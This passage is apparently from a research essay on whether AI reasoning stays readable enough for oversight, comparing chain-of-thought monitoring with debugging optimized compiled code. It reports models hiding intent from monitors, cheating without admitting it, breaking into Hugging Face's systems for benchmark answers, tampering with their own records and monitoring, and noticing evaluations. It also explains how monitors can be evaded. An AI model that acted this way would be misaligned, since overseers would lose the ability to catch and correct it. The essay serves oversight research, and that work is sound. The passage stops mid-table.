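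Neural networks are harder to read than compiled programs. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, whereas most bytes in a program's memory hold one thing at a time. One explanation, given in Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Small test networks, for example, can store five features in two dimensions. Olah also points out that training turns a goal directly into parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Interpretability researchers therefore have to write a readable version from scratch, whereas a decompiler tries to reconstruct source code that once existed.

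| Method | What it recovers | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Debugger with debug information | Source names, positions and recorded values | Values the compiler did not record, and errors in its records |
| Decompiler | The operations in the machine code | Original names, some types, deleted variables and the author's purpose |
| Vocabulary projection | Tokens that score highest for a hidden state | How they fit together, and ideas that no single token expresses |
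| Probe | A score for one chosen property | Whether the score still means the same in new situations |
| Activation-to-text decoder | A description from which much of the activation can be rebuilt | Which claims are true, and whether the model used that information |

A programmer can test a decompiled function by compiling it and comparing its results with the original's. Dilgren and Wiegreffe similarly test a proposed formula by changing the numbers in a question and checking whether the next run gives the result the formula predicts. Most descriptions of what a larger model intends do not predict anything so exact. Olah expects fully understanding a real network to be harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel from its machine code, but thinks it may still be possible.

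## How readable is the reasoning of the leading models?

Tools for reading activations cannot yet replace written reasoning, so overseers still depend heavily on what the leading models write. Until late 2025, researchers had few tests of how much a monitor could learn from that text, and the tests' methods varied too much to compare easily. Results since then were fairly reassuring at first but worsened during 2026.

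### The baseline of December 2025

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with a total of 24 environments, or task settings. To score a monitor, researchers must already know what it should have found. OpenAI arranged this in three ways:

- In an intervention evaluation, researchers change one thing in the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to find evidence of the change in the reasoning. It must therefore detect why the model acted differently, not just that it did.
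- In a process evaluation, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which one the model took.
- In an outcome-property evaluation, researchers can check the output itself, for example to see whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict the result from the model's reasoning or actions.

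Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on these evaluations, also proposed a new score, called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

This is the hint score that Xiong and colleagues later used. It multiplies the share of real cases flagged by the share of other cases not flagged, and it works better than accuracy when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model cheats on 50 of 1,000 tasks. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time but scores 0 × 1 = 0. A monitor that flags 40 of the 50 cheating attempts and 95 of the 950 honest ones is right only 89.5% of the time but scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

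OpenAI tested its own reasoning models up to GPT-5 Thinking, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. It could read the full reasoning of all of them. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors did very poorly on one test, Scruples, which checks whether they can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

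Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. To test how model size affects this, OpenAI trained a series of models, using about a hundred times as much computation in initial training for the largest as for the smallest, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. A small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reached the same level of ability with less reasoning, probably because the large one can do more in each forward pass. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern well, so chance may explain some of the differences.

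Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability at this stage. In two of OpenAI's leading training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI still listed ways in which more reinforcement learning could reduce it, including limits on thinking time or tokens, which encourage shorter reasoning.

Questioning a model afterwards could also give monitors more information. OpenAI kept the original conversation, asked a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the model reason again before replying. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. Monitors gained more when they read the new reasoning as well as the reply, so the reasoning must have contained information the reply left out.

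These results suggest that monitors would probably catch less if models began to write less, whether to save money or because they no longer needed the steps. In April 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for g-mean², so others could check this on newer models. It also added a filter to the intervention evaluations. A model's answers vary from run to run, so an answer may change after a hint just by chance, and the filter reduces the influence of questions where chance dominates.

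### Control over the reasoning text

A g-mean² score measures how well a monitor did in a particular test. Researchers also want to know what a model could do if it had a reason to hide something, so they track two abilities. CoT controllability is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, for example by leaving out a topic. No-CoT ability is what it can do without written reasoning.

According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model whose system card (the safety report released with it) covered controllability, a model's ability to control its own reasoning. Almost all reasoning models failed at this. In its March 2026 study, OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control, but that the advantage tapered off with size. Control fell with longer reasoning and with further training, which gave OpenAI reason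 to hope that better reasoning models would remain bad at disguising their reasoning.

In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues were less hopeful in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Drawing on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, NGOs and universities, they predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless someone found an effective way to prevent it.

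### GPT-6 Astra writes less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

In OpenAI's tests for Astra's system card, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than it had with Sol, but one that saw only the model's actions did better than before. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said the monitors OpenAI uses in practice, which see both, still worked reliably.

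Most of the decline came from shorter or missing reasoning. When Astra reasoned at length, its reasoning usually still gave a monitor enough information, which fits the results from 2025. Monitorability fell most on tests of destructive actions, sabotage tasks and health questions. On some other tests, Astra was almost perfectly monitorable or about as monitorable as Sol.

When Astra writes out its reasoning, the text is compressed, so a thousand tokens can cover more work than a thousand of Sol's. Anwar and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty showed that compression alone need not do much harm. But if Astra answers without writing any reasoning, a monitor can read only the answer and the actions.

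OpenAI measured controllability, or how often a model follows instructions about its reasoning, by comparing chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's cheating was harder to detect when it was asked to be less monitorable than when it was asked to be more monitorable, but asking it to be more monitorable made the cheating no easier to detect than it normally is. So developers can't recover the missing information just by asking the model for it.

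Astra and other recent models evade monitors more often than earlier ones did when researchers instruct them to avoid detection, but mostly on simpler tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide one line of reasoning inside text about something else, and concluded that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. But the danger may also extend to tasks that need more, because a model could write down harmless-looking facts, such as file names or dates, that help with a forbidden task and leave out only what it wants them for.

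OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But this could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was harder to detect. Monitoring actions as well as reasoning reduces this ambiguity, although it may miss a model that deliberately performs badly on a test, because its actions can look like a genuine failure.

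### Forty minutes of mathematics without notes

AISI measured no-CoT ability with mathematics problems that it ranked by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. In September, it estimated that, without writing any steps, Astra could solve problems that would take such a student 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model. AISI warned that the figure might be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems during training and remembered the answers. AISI also had little time for testing and had not finished evaluating Astra as an agent.

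AISI estimated in December that Astra's horizon without reasoning was about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for the models it had tested before, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That is nearly seven times the previous best. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

The 40-minute horizon is measured in students' time, so it does not mean that Astra can plan in secret for 40 minutes. Students spend time on routine arithmetic and on approaches that fail, whereas a network may recognize the type of problem at once or do much of the work in parallel. Skill at competition mathematics may also not carry over to deceiving an overseer. Still, after an increase this large, a monitor can rely less on hard problems forcing a model to write down its reasoning.

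### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth. Its source said the technique had improved performance but meant Astra would reveal less of its thinking. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report but confirmed that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. The company said it had not intended the change.

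The report caused alarm partly because developers had warned against such designs. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper recommending that developers measure and report monitorability. Critics also worried that under competition a small loss of readability could grow quickly in the next model, because a developer can add loops to a looped model without adding parameters.

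Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra has far less opaque serial depth than the feedback designs where it is very high. Several critics accepted his statement and withdrew their strongest claims. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some looping, but notes that the statement doesn't confirm it, since OpenAI could have doubled the number of ordinary layers instead. He attributes Astra's performance mainly to better training methods and data.

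The comparison with GPT-4 leaves some doubt because GPT-4 dates from 2023, while monitorability fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, the increase in depth from Sol to Astra could be more than a factor of two.

AISI's mathematics test gives an outside reason to question whether so small a change in depth could fully explain the increase in Astra's no-CoT horizon. In Thinking Machines' research model, three passes instead of one made the horizon only 2.3 times as long, while AISI's September figures for Astra imply an 8.6-fold increase. Either Astra's depth grew by more than Pachocki's statement suggests, or something other than depth accounts for much of the increase.

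Counting loops can also miss some of a model's depth. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them when processing later ones. The paper on Huginn, the early looped model, describes a memory-saving method that lets an early loop for the current token read results from a late loop for a previous token. A hidden computation could then continue across tokens, and its possible length would grow with the text. Pachocki's figure rules this out for Astra only if it covers the longest path through the whole computation, rather than just the path for a single token.

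### Better prediction and less need for notes

OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the decline to Astra's greater intelligence rather than to its architecture or direct pressure on its reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) concedes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" and gives several reasons. Models have become much better at solving problems without written reasoning because their initial training has improved, and better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it. They also increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI models and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free from pressure.

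The link with initial training has a plausible mechanism. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2. If it gave each a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. During initial training, the model must make each prediction in a single forward pass, without writing notes. If a text contains a problem followed directly by its answer, a model that can solve the problem internally will predict the answer better. Training for lower perplexity therefore also trains the model to work out more without writing it down.

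OpenAI's November study found this link in practice. It also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, so architecture can matter even if it did little in Astra's case. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks all leading developers to publish both figures for their models, as OpenAI has done. Newer models have lower perplexity but also differ from older ones in many other ways, so such correlations may have other causes. OpenAI's 2025 experiment with models of different sizes supports the same explanation and is less open to this objection because all its models received the same reinforcement learning.

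### Reinforcement learning and accidental pressure

Better prediction does not obviously explain why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning. Korbak, who investigated the increase at OpenAI, found that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations of models, control was also strongly correlated with the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought.

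These findings may be connected, because greater control could be partly a by-product of greater ability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps is freer to omit some of them, or to write whatever the instructions require, than a model that needs them to reach an answer. Ability doesn't fully explain the change, though, because OpenAI's November study also linked greater control to reinforcement learning and model-generated training data.

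Developers may also have unintentionally put pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI has said that it put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some recent models. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Rewards for safe-looking answers can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning.

Astra's monitorability declined most on several kinds of task where a grader might object to what the model wrote, such as sabotage, destructive actions and health advice. That fits this suspicion, but greater ability could produce a similar pattern, because a model may need less written reasoning to delete a file or answer a health question than to solve a hard mathematics problem. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare suspicious and innocent tasks that require equally long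 reasoning. If the reasoning became shorter only on the suspicious tasks, ability alone would be a poor explanation.

Astra shortened its reasoning more than usual when it was doing something forbidden and OpenAI had told it about a monitor. This shows that Astra can adapt its written reasoning to the situation, but not how it learned to do so. It may have learned partly from its training data, which now probably includes many public discussions of how developers monitor AI reasoning.

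### The wider trend in December 2026

A decline in only one company's models might reflect that company's choices, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on pre-release tests of models from several developers. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

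AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI limited this result to models given explicit instructions, and gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

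Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions of Gemini. That decline makes it less likely that a design unique to Astra explains the whole trend, though Google may have made similar changes. In one test, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 wrote in its reasoning about whether it was being evaluated. Researchers can easily read such remarks and see that the model may behave differently outside tests. The absence of such remarks is less informative, because a model may suspect a test without writing so, as the decoded activations of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested.

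Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models until Astra caught up. The accidental grading at Anthropic may be one reason. Newer versions don't always have more control, however. With one of the test prompts, Mythos Preview had more than the later Mythos 5.1. These findings don't measure how clearly Claude or Gemini writes, so they show less about legibility than about how far a monitor can rely on the text.

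Investigators have still found written reasoning very useful. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR, which evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

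Readable text also helps only if someone reads it. Mills reports that one researcher who analysed the Hugging Face incident described so much activity that people could not realistically monitor such agents without more AI. OpenAI was not monitoring those runs at the time, but it has since extended monitoring to complete records of its internal agents' work, including their reasoning.

### How much of the loss comes from efficiency?

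A company can pursue efficiency directly by rewarding models for writing less. Pachocki doesn't list such a reward among the causes of the decline. OpenAI could still have used one, and shorter reasoning saves money, but nothing it has published on Astra attributes a measurable share of the decline to a length penalty.

Recurrent depth is a more plausible way for efficiency to have contributed, because it lets a model do more computation with the same number of parameters. If looping multiplied Astra's no-CoT horizon by 2.3, as it did for Thinking Machines' research model, other causes would have to account for a further factor of about 3.7 on AISI's September figures, or 2.9 on its December ones. Contamination could explain some of that. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ greatly in size and took different tests, but it suggests that a modest amount of looping would not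 explain the whole increase.

Greater capability therefore probably explains more of the increase in unwritten reasoning than deliberate cost-cutting does. The two are hard to separate completely, because a model that solves a problem in fewer written steps is both more capable and cheaper to run. The causes of the drop in monitorability are even harder to separate, because that drop also depends on which steps the model leaves out. Researchers have not established how much reinforcement learning, accidental grading and the model's access to information that someone may be reading each affect which steps are omitted.

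## Does the history of compiled code predict what will happen to AI reasoning?

Researchers have systematically measured the readability of AI reasoning only since about 2025, while the record for compilers covers more than forty years. That record can help predict what will happen to AI reasoning only where the two cases work the same way.

### What carries over

In the function f, the compiler removed x because no later result needed the stored value. Reasoning steps that a model must write down to solve a hard task are much like values the program still needs, which no correct optimization may discard. Steps it writes out of habit are more like x, which unoptimized code keeps in memory only because nothing has removed it. Habitual reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour that a monitor would otherwise miss, but Korbak and colleagues don't consider monitoring robust if it depends on this.

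However, training doesn't always remove such steps. A compiler deletes any useless assignment it finds, but training removes a useless sentence only if the sentence lowers the reward, as it does under a length penalty. Without such a penalty, a useless sentence may remain for a long time.

In both fields, the loss of inspectability is mostly a side effect. No compiler developer set out to hide x from programmers, and OpenAI says it did not intend GPT-6 Astra to write out its reasoning less often. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* notes that developers do not routinely track many of the properties oversight relies on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

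Repairs come late in both fields too. LLVM adopted key instructions 25 years after researchers published the idea. For AI, UK AISI judges that new methods of oversight are not yet mature enough to make up for the erosion of existing ones. AI developers also have less time. Hennessy's 1982 method for finding noncurrent variables remained valid for about a decade, until compilers no longer met its assumptions. AISI published its forecast for AI oversight in May 2026, and by December Taylor and colleagues had found some properties weakening faster than they had expected.

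### No source text to map back to

A compiler applies a series of separate transformations, each with a definite rule. When it replaces x with 2a, it can record the replacement for the debugger. Compiler developers sometimes forget to write the code that makes this record, but they know what the record should contain.

Training adjusts billions of parameters slightly at every step. No adjustment corresponds to an operation such as "moved the multiplication from the text into layer 20", so there is nothing comparable to record. A developer can save a copy of the model after each step and compare them, but the comparison gives only a long list of changed numbers.

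Without a source, researchers also have no standard for deciding when the view is wrong. The test for a noncurrent variable and CompCert's correctness proof both compare the machine code with the source, but a sentence in a chain of thought has no original to compare it with. Researchers therefore have to build a reference themselves, for example by planting hints. Such tests can show how often a model leaves out an influence the researchers know about, but not whether a particular sentence in an ordinary transcript is true.

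Overseers therefore lack one of a debugger's most useful functions, which is to report that a value is missing. No monitor can reliably mark where in a chain of thought the model skipped a step.

### Working notes rather than source code

A chain of thought is closer to the notes someone makes while solving a problem than to source code, although people can read both. Korbak and colleagues write that it can serve as latent variables in the computation, meaning intermediate quantities that help determine the result. If a model depends on these notes to reach the answer, removing them changes the answer. Debug information has never had this protection, because a program runs just as well without it.

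The same property makes readable reasoning harder to preserve. A debugging table is separate from the running code, but the words a monitor reads in a chain of thought are also the steps the model computes with, so a developer who makes those steps more efficient changes what the monitor sees. A model could write a separate explanation after finishing its work, but the work wouldn't depend on that explanation being right.

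Notes are also incomplete. A person doing long division writes down the digits but not why they want the answer. CyberScoop reports on AISI research in which every model tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often did not mention it in their chains of thought and did not reliably admit it when asked. If a debugging table omits a value that the compiler could have recorded, developers can treat that as a bug and fix it. But a model that omits its cheating from its notes has not malfunctioned by the standard of its training, which rewarded it for the result.

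The history of compiled code is therefore misleading in two opposite ways. It makes a readable view seem easier to keep than it is for AI, but it also leaves out the protection that AI reasoning has while a task is too hard for the model to do without written notes.

### What changes when someone is reading

A program should run the same way whether or not anyone reads its debug information, and compilers break this rule only by accident. Bugs that a debugger fails to show probably survive longer than others, but nothing in the program creates new bugs because a debugger would miss them.

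Reinforcement learning can train a model to evade its monitor, because it strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the monitor missed something. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, a model penalized for suspicious reasoning went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Unlike a better debugger, which is purely a gain for programmers, a better monitor helps overseers only as long as developers don't use it in a way that trains the model to evade it.

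People can also put pressure on the text of a model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish their models' internal chains of thought, because readers outside the company could push developers to "sanitize" them. Compiler developers don't face this pressure, because people don't take offence at the values of a program's variables.

According to UK AISI, frontier models are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. An ordinary program usually does the same thing in a debugger as it does for a customer who gives it the same input. Some bugs vanish in a debugger, but that happens because the debugger slows the program down and changes its timing, not because the program detects what the programmer is looking for. Compiler history contains no case in which inspecting a program trained it to mislead, so it is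 no guide to how serious that problem could become.

### Rebuilding without the optimization

Programmers can recompile the same source code with optimization turned off. Some bugs appear in only one of the two versions, but what they learn from the unoptimized version usually applies to the optimized one.

To undo a length penalty, an AI developer would have to repeat part of the training without it. This would produce a different model, which might behave differently, and its reasoning would explain its own actions, not the first model's.

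Some designs come a little closer to an off switch. Users of Thinking Machines' research model can run its looped layers once instead of three times, which shortens the hidden computation between tokens. But a single pass also limits what the model can work out without writing, so it may reach a different answer. A network trained with CODI can solve a problem either in writing or in hidden states. The two methods may reach the same answer by different steps, so the written solution does not reveal the hidden steps.

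### Who needs the readable version?

Programmers need debuggers to do their jobs, but that need did not guarantee good ones. Readable views of optimized code improved most where someone had an additional reason to invest in them. Sony did so for its games, Netflix to make its code faster, and the developers of the Java virtual machine HotSpot because they might have to undo optimizations.

AI developers have their own uses for readable reasoning. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a survey of the debate from the research group Aether, points out that reading it helps developers and customers find out why a model ignored an instruction and write a better one. Developers can also use the text to build misuse detectors. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a safety training method, trains models on written reasoning.

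In a comment on the survey, a reader suggested that legible reasoning could also make models more capable. A model could review its own text, insert a remark such as "I made a mistake here", continue from that point and train on the edited version if the result improved. Readable text would then help both performance and oversight, much as HotSpot's records help both speed and debugging. The survey's author agreed that the point was worth adding, but expected models with hidden reasoning to develop ways to reflect on it too, though perhaps with more difficulty.

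Developers also need the reasoning text to investigate incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But most everyday uses don't require the text to be as revealing as oversight does. A developer correcting a badly worded prompt needs to see where the model misunderstood it, but an overseer looking for sabotage needs the model to reveal something it may have learned to leave out. Everyday debugging therefore gives developers a reason to keep reasoning in plain language, but little reason to make sure it mentions misbehaviour. Customers also have less reason to insist on readable reasoning if developers don't show them the original text.

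Cost, however, favors less legible reasoning. Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that recurrent depth, or looping, can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. He also reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI has already given up some possible efficiency to keep reasoning inspectable, much as LLVM did when it made extended variable lifetimes the default at -Og.

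Competition could make such restraint hard to sustain. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Before OpenAI's chief scientist responded to the reports, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

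A compiler that produces poor debug information mainly harms the programmers who use it, and they can complain or switch to another. If an AI model is hard to oversee, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it and have no say in how it reasons. So AI developers are likely to invest less in readable reasoning than the public would want, even if the developers find it useful themselves.

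### Will models stop reasoning in text?

Hidden reasoning is a much bigger problem for oversight when it can continue for a long time. Researchers often call long chains of it neuralese. The Aether survey sets the threshold at 10,000 "heavy" operations in sequence, such as matrix multiplications, without an intermediate result that people can understand. It counts five of these operations per layer in Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers, or 470 in one forward pass. A model this deep would need a hidden chain of more than 21 passes to cross the threshold.

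By the same rough count, Inkling 2 Mini's 48 layers, including repeats, amount to only 240 operations before it writes the next token, so its modest looping leaves it far below the threshold for neuralese. Cai and colleagues' hidden-stream model has 32 layers, or 160 operations per token, but its stream carries over from one token to the next. It could therefore pass the threshold after 63 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

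One argument for a shift is that a token carries far less information than the hidden state behind it, so a model that could pass on the whole state might reason better. But much of the discarded information may be useless. Reducing the state to a token may even help, because the early layers can then specialize in processing the next input instead of handling everything left over from the previous one.

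Hidden reasoning has also become more practical to train as reinforcement learning has taken up a larger share of training. Feedback between tokens greatly slows initial training, but it slows reinforcement learning much less, because the model already has to generate its attempts one token at a time. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, developers until recently used about a hundred times as much computation for initial training as for later stages, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply roughly equal amounts.

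In principle, a model that can reason both in hidden states and in text can do everything a text-only model can, and can use hidden states whenever they are more efficient. Such a model could therefore be better, but developers may not be able to train one at a reasonable cost.

Text starts with a large advantage over hidden reasoning because models learn from a huge body of writing in which people spell out their steps, and no comparable collection of hidden thoughts exists. Models also eventually have to produce emails, essays and code, so hidden concepts very different from human ones would have to be translated. If the concepts were similar to human ones, reasoning in them would have less advantage over reasoning in text.

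Limits on training time also discourage deeper computation. Developers rarely train a model for more than about six months, because newer chips and methods would overtake it. Deeper computation makes each training step slower, so fewer steps fit into that period. Developers can process more examples per step to compensate, but beyond a certain point this helps very little.

The survey also reports that researchers have known since 1994 that long recurrent computations can be unstable in training, and that nobody had made neuralese work at scale. The feedback designs of 2026 weaken this argument somewhat because they take less compute to train, but so far they exist only in small models.

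The survey's author reached no confident conclusion. A prediction market at the time put the chance that the first transformative AI systems would reason mainly in text at 47%, and the author was slightly more optimistic. Another reader argued, and the author agreed, that if neuralese brought a meaningful gain in ability, every leading company, including Anthropic, would adopt it despite the loss of oversight. Much therefore depends on the size of the gain. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the gain was attractive but not obviously decisive, since the hidden stream also slowed the model down.

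Astra's case suggests that keeping models below the threshold would not be enough to keep them monitorable. Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

### What 25 experts expected in May 2026

*Loss of Oversight*, AISI's May 2026 report, gives the broadest published survey of expert opinion on this question. Taylor and colleagues also drew on the literature and their own analysis, so their forecast that inspectability will erode is the institute's judgment rather than a tally of the experts' views.

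The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over. They also disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it would, developers would have less need to read a model's reasoning, and a shift to latent reasoning would matter less.

The report lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. A rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. Several of these problems could share a cause, such as a general increase in ability, so one cannot combine their probabilities as if they were independent.

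Models could also stop relying on text outside the chain of thought. Today's systems mostly store memories and send messages to one another in writing. Future ones might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their parameters while in use. One reader of the Aether survey compared such continual learning to neuralese, since it also carries information forward in a form people can't read. The survey's author was less worried, because a model that learned a dangerous fact this way would still have to write out any plan it couldn't complete in one forward pass. That argument applies only to new plans, because a model could also store a plan it had already worked out.

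Many of the experts were more hopeful about training models to be honest or to confess misbehaviour. They thought that, with enough effort, such training could become central to oversight as models rely less on written reasoning. They disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use.

Taylor's personal view is that when AI systems deliberately misbehave today, people can usually catch them, either by reading the reasoning or because the models admit it. But he worries that oversight may now be on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. Programmers in the late 1970s might have said the same about compilers that still translated each statement in order.

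### How far the history reaches

Compiler history is good evidence that optimization hides some of what an inspector could otherwise see, even when the compiler works perfectly and nobody wants to hide anything. The same should happen in AI wherever training penalizes extra text and the model can do the task without it. But this does not show that efficiency caused most of the recent decline in inspectability.

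The history of compiled code only partly supports the claim that people can predict what will be lost. Someone who knew that history would have expected optional steps to disappear before necessary ones, and developers to be slow to notice and repair the damage, but could not have predicted that Astra's monitorability would fall most on tasks such as sabotage and health advice. Compiler researchers made much more precise predictions because they knew the rules of each transformation, but even those predictions failed when the rules changed.

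Programmers have recovered many variables and most of the chain of calls in optimized code, with slowdowns that were usually between zero and about 12%, larger files, and a great deal of work. For software, this contradicts the strongest claim, that nobody can restore inspectability without giving up too much. Programmers could do this because they had the source code, could record what the compiler changed, and could rebuild the program without optimization. AI developers have no direct equivalent of any of these, and their models may learn to evade the monitor. The success with compiled code is therefore weak evidence that developers can keep AI reasoning readable without giving up much, but the obstacles do not show that they will have to give up too much.

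## Which safeguards would keep AI reasoning inspectable, and at what price?

AI developers can choose what to reward in training, which model to run and how much hidden computation to allow, although they cannot recompile a model without its optimizations. Researchers have proposed safeguards for each of these choices. Most have a rough counterpart in compiler practice, but their drawbacks are less certain because researchers have measured few of them.

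### Keeping rewards off the reasoning

A compiler should produce the same machine code whether or not a programmer asks for debug information. The closest rule for AI is that training should never reward or penalize the content of a model's chain of thought. A model trained this way gains nothing directly by leaving a bad intention out of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when developers penalized "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. OpenAI has since described the rule as an ongoing commitment for its leading models.

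The rule limits the use of training methods such as process supervision, in which developers reward good intermediate steps as well as good results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this method might make models safer, and that future research could show it is worth using even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

Another drawback is that protecting the reasoning from pressure may mean hiding it from users. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki writes that it did so mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the text, and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it.

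If developers hide the reasoning text, outsiders can't check whether it is still informative. Guan and colleagues had to leave recent Gemini and Claude models out of their 2025 comparison because those models' interfaces provided only summaries of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose giving selected third parties access to the full text. They also want developers to publish four indicators: how natural the language is, how faithful the reasoning is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning improves that detection. In their audit, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

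The rule is also hard to keep. Guan and colleagues call the boundary around the reasoning "porous" because rewards for answers can indirectly affect the reasoning, and because one step in OpenAI's deliberative alignment selects reasoning by its content. Developers have also graded reasoning by accident.

Guan and colleagues deliberately applied such pressure to models the size of OpenAI's o4-mini to find out whether the evaluations would detect it. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became drastically shorter, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". The evaluations easily detected the change. The researchers penalized another model for mentioning three topics, including cheating on tests, and only one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline. They suspect that those topics rarely came up in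 training. A developer could therefore miss narrow pressure unless its tests happen to cover the affected topic.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage, as Anwar and colleagues did with their mutual-information training. But this training rewards the reasoning, so a company that uses it has to give up the simple version of the rule.

### Running a smaller model for longer

Programmers can make a program easier to inspect by compiling it with fewer optimizations, but the code runs more slowly. An AI developer can similarly replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, smaller models were often easier to monitor than larger ones of the same ability, but they needed more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

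OpenAI measured ability as the average score on science questions, competition mathematics and programming problems. The invented figures below illustrate the extra computation required. Suppose a large model with 100 billion active parameters and a small one with 25 billion reach the same score, but the small one needs six times as many tokens. A monitor with 10 billion parameters reads everything they write. As before, each parameter takes about two operations per token.

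| | Large model, short reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
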